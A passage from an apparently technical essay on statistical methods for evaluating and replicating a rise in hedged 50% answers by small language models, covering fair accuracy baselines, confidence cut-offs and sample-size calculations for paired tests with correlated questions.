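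A fairer comparison keeps the same number of answers from each version, such as the 32 furthest from 50%. With two prices, all 32 are right. The full panel has only 24 unhedged answers, so we must also include eight of the sixteen hedged ones. If a hedge counts as a no, about 3.5 of those eight will be right on average, for an overall accuracy of 86%. Always saying no would be right on about 80% of the same questions.

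The eight hedged answers need to be drawn at random many times. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) averages over 200 such draws, because breaking ties by file order can let some pattern in that order affect the result. It also recalculates the accuracy of random selection for each set of images, since a fixed baseline would be wrong when the sets differ in difficulty.

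Repeated confidence values also limit which cut-offs a user can choose for rejecting answers. According to *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, a user of Qwen3-32B who rejected the 23.6% least confident answers on one task would get 97.9% accuracy on the rest. Reaching 98% would require the next available cut-off, which rejects 39.7%. For the small model with the full panel, the first possible cut-off rejects 40% of the answers.

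The simplest method is to score every question, including hedges at their stated 50%, and report how many yes-or-no questions the model took a side on.

### How many questions a replication needs

A paired test learns only from the questions whose answers change. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* therefore treats their number as the real sample size. In one of its comparisons, 35 of 200 questions changed, and the smallest difference that the test would detect 80% of the time was 8.3 percentage points. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses a formula that we can rearrange to find the number of questions:

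n = 7.85 × d / δ²

Here δ is the rise in the share of hedged answers, and d is the share of questions that change in either direction. The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05. If 15% of questions become hedged and 5% stop being hedged, δ is 0.10, d is 0.20, and n is 7.85 × 0.20 / 0.10², or 157.

| Rise in hedging | Questions that change | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
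| 30 points | 35% | 31 |
| 20 points | 30% | 59 |
| 10 points | 20% | 157 |
| 5 points | 15% | 471 |

Planning a replication to detect a rise of 10 points is safer than planning for 30 points, the small model's rise over all 40 questions. About 30 questions might be enough to detect a rise as large as the original, but that result attracted attention because it was large, and surprising results often shrink in replications. A study planned for the smaller rise would also be useful if it found nothing, because a rise as large as the original would then be very unlikely.

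A study should include about 157 yes questions and 157 no questions, enough to test each kind separately. Showing that hedging rises 10 points more on one kind than on the other would take about twice as many of each, because the difference between two changes is less certain than either change.

The required number rises further when questions are related. If each date supplies m questions, and r is the correlation between the changes on the same date, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × r. For one pair of models on a test with 14 subjects, Kotawala reports that the required number was 432 if all questions were independent and 13,621 once the calculation allowed for similarities within subjects. Each subject had about 860 questions, so even a weak correlation had a large effect.

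An experimenter can limit the problem by spreading the questions over many dates. With five questions per date and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4, which raises 157 to 220. A convincing replication would therefore need about 440 questions, half with the answer yes. The correlation of 0.1 is a guess, so the experimenter should first estimate it in a small pilot. Four versions of each question and ten answers to each version would require 17,600 short replies, which is not many for a model with 3 billion parameters.

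Asking one trained model more questions would measure its result more precisely, but showing whether the same training usually produces that result would take more training runs. If each of Aggarwal's five other trained versions were equally likely to show a rise or a fall, all five would show a rise only 1 time in 32. The original model should not count as a sixth, because its answers suggested the hypothesis.
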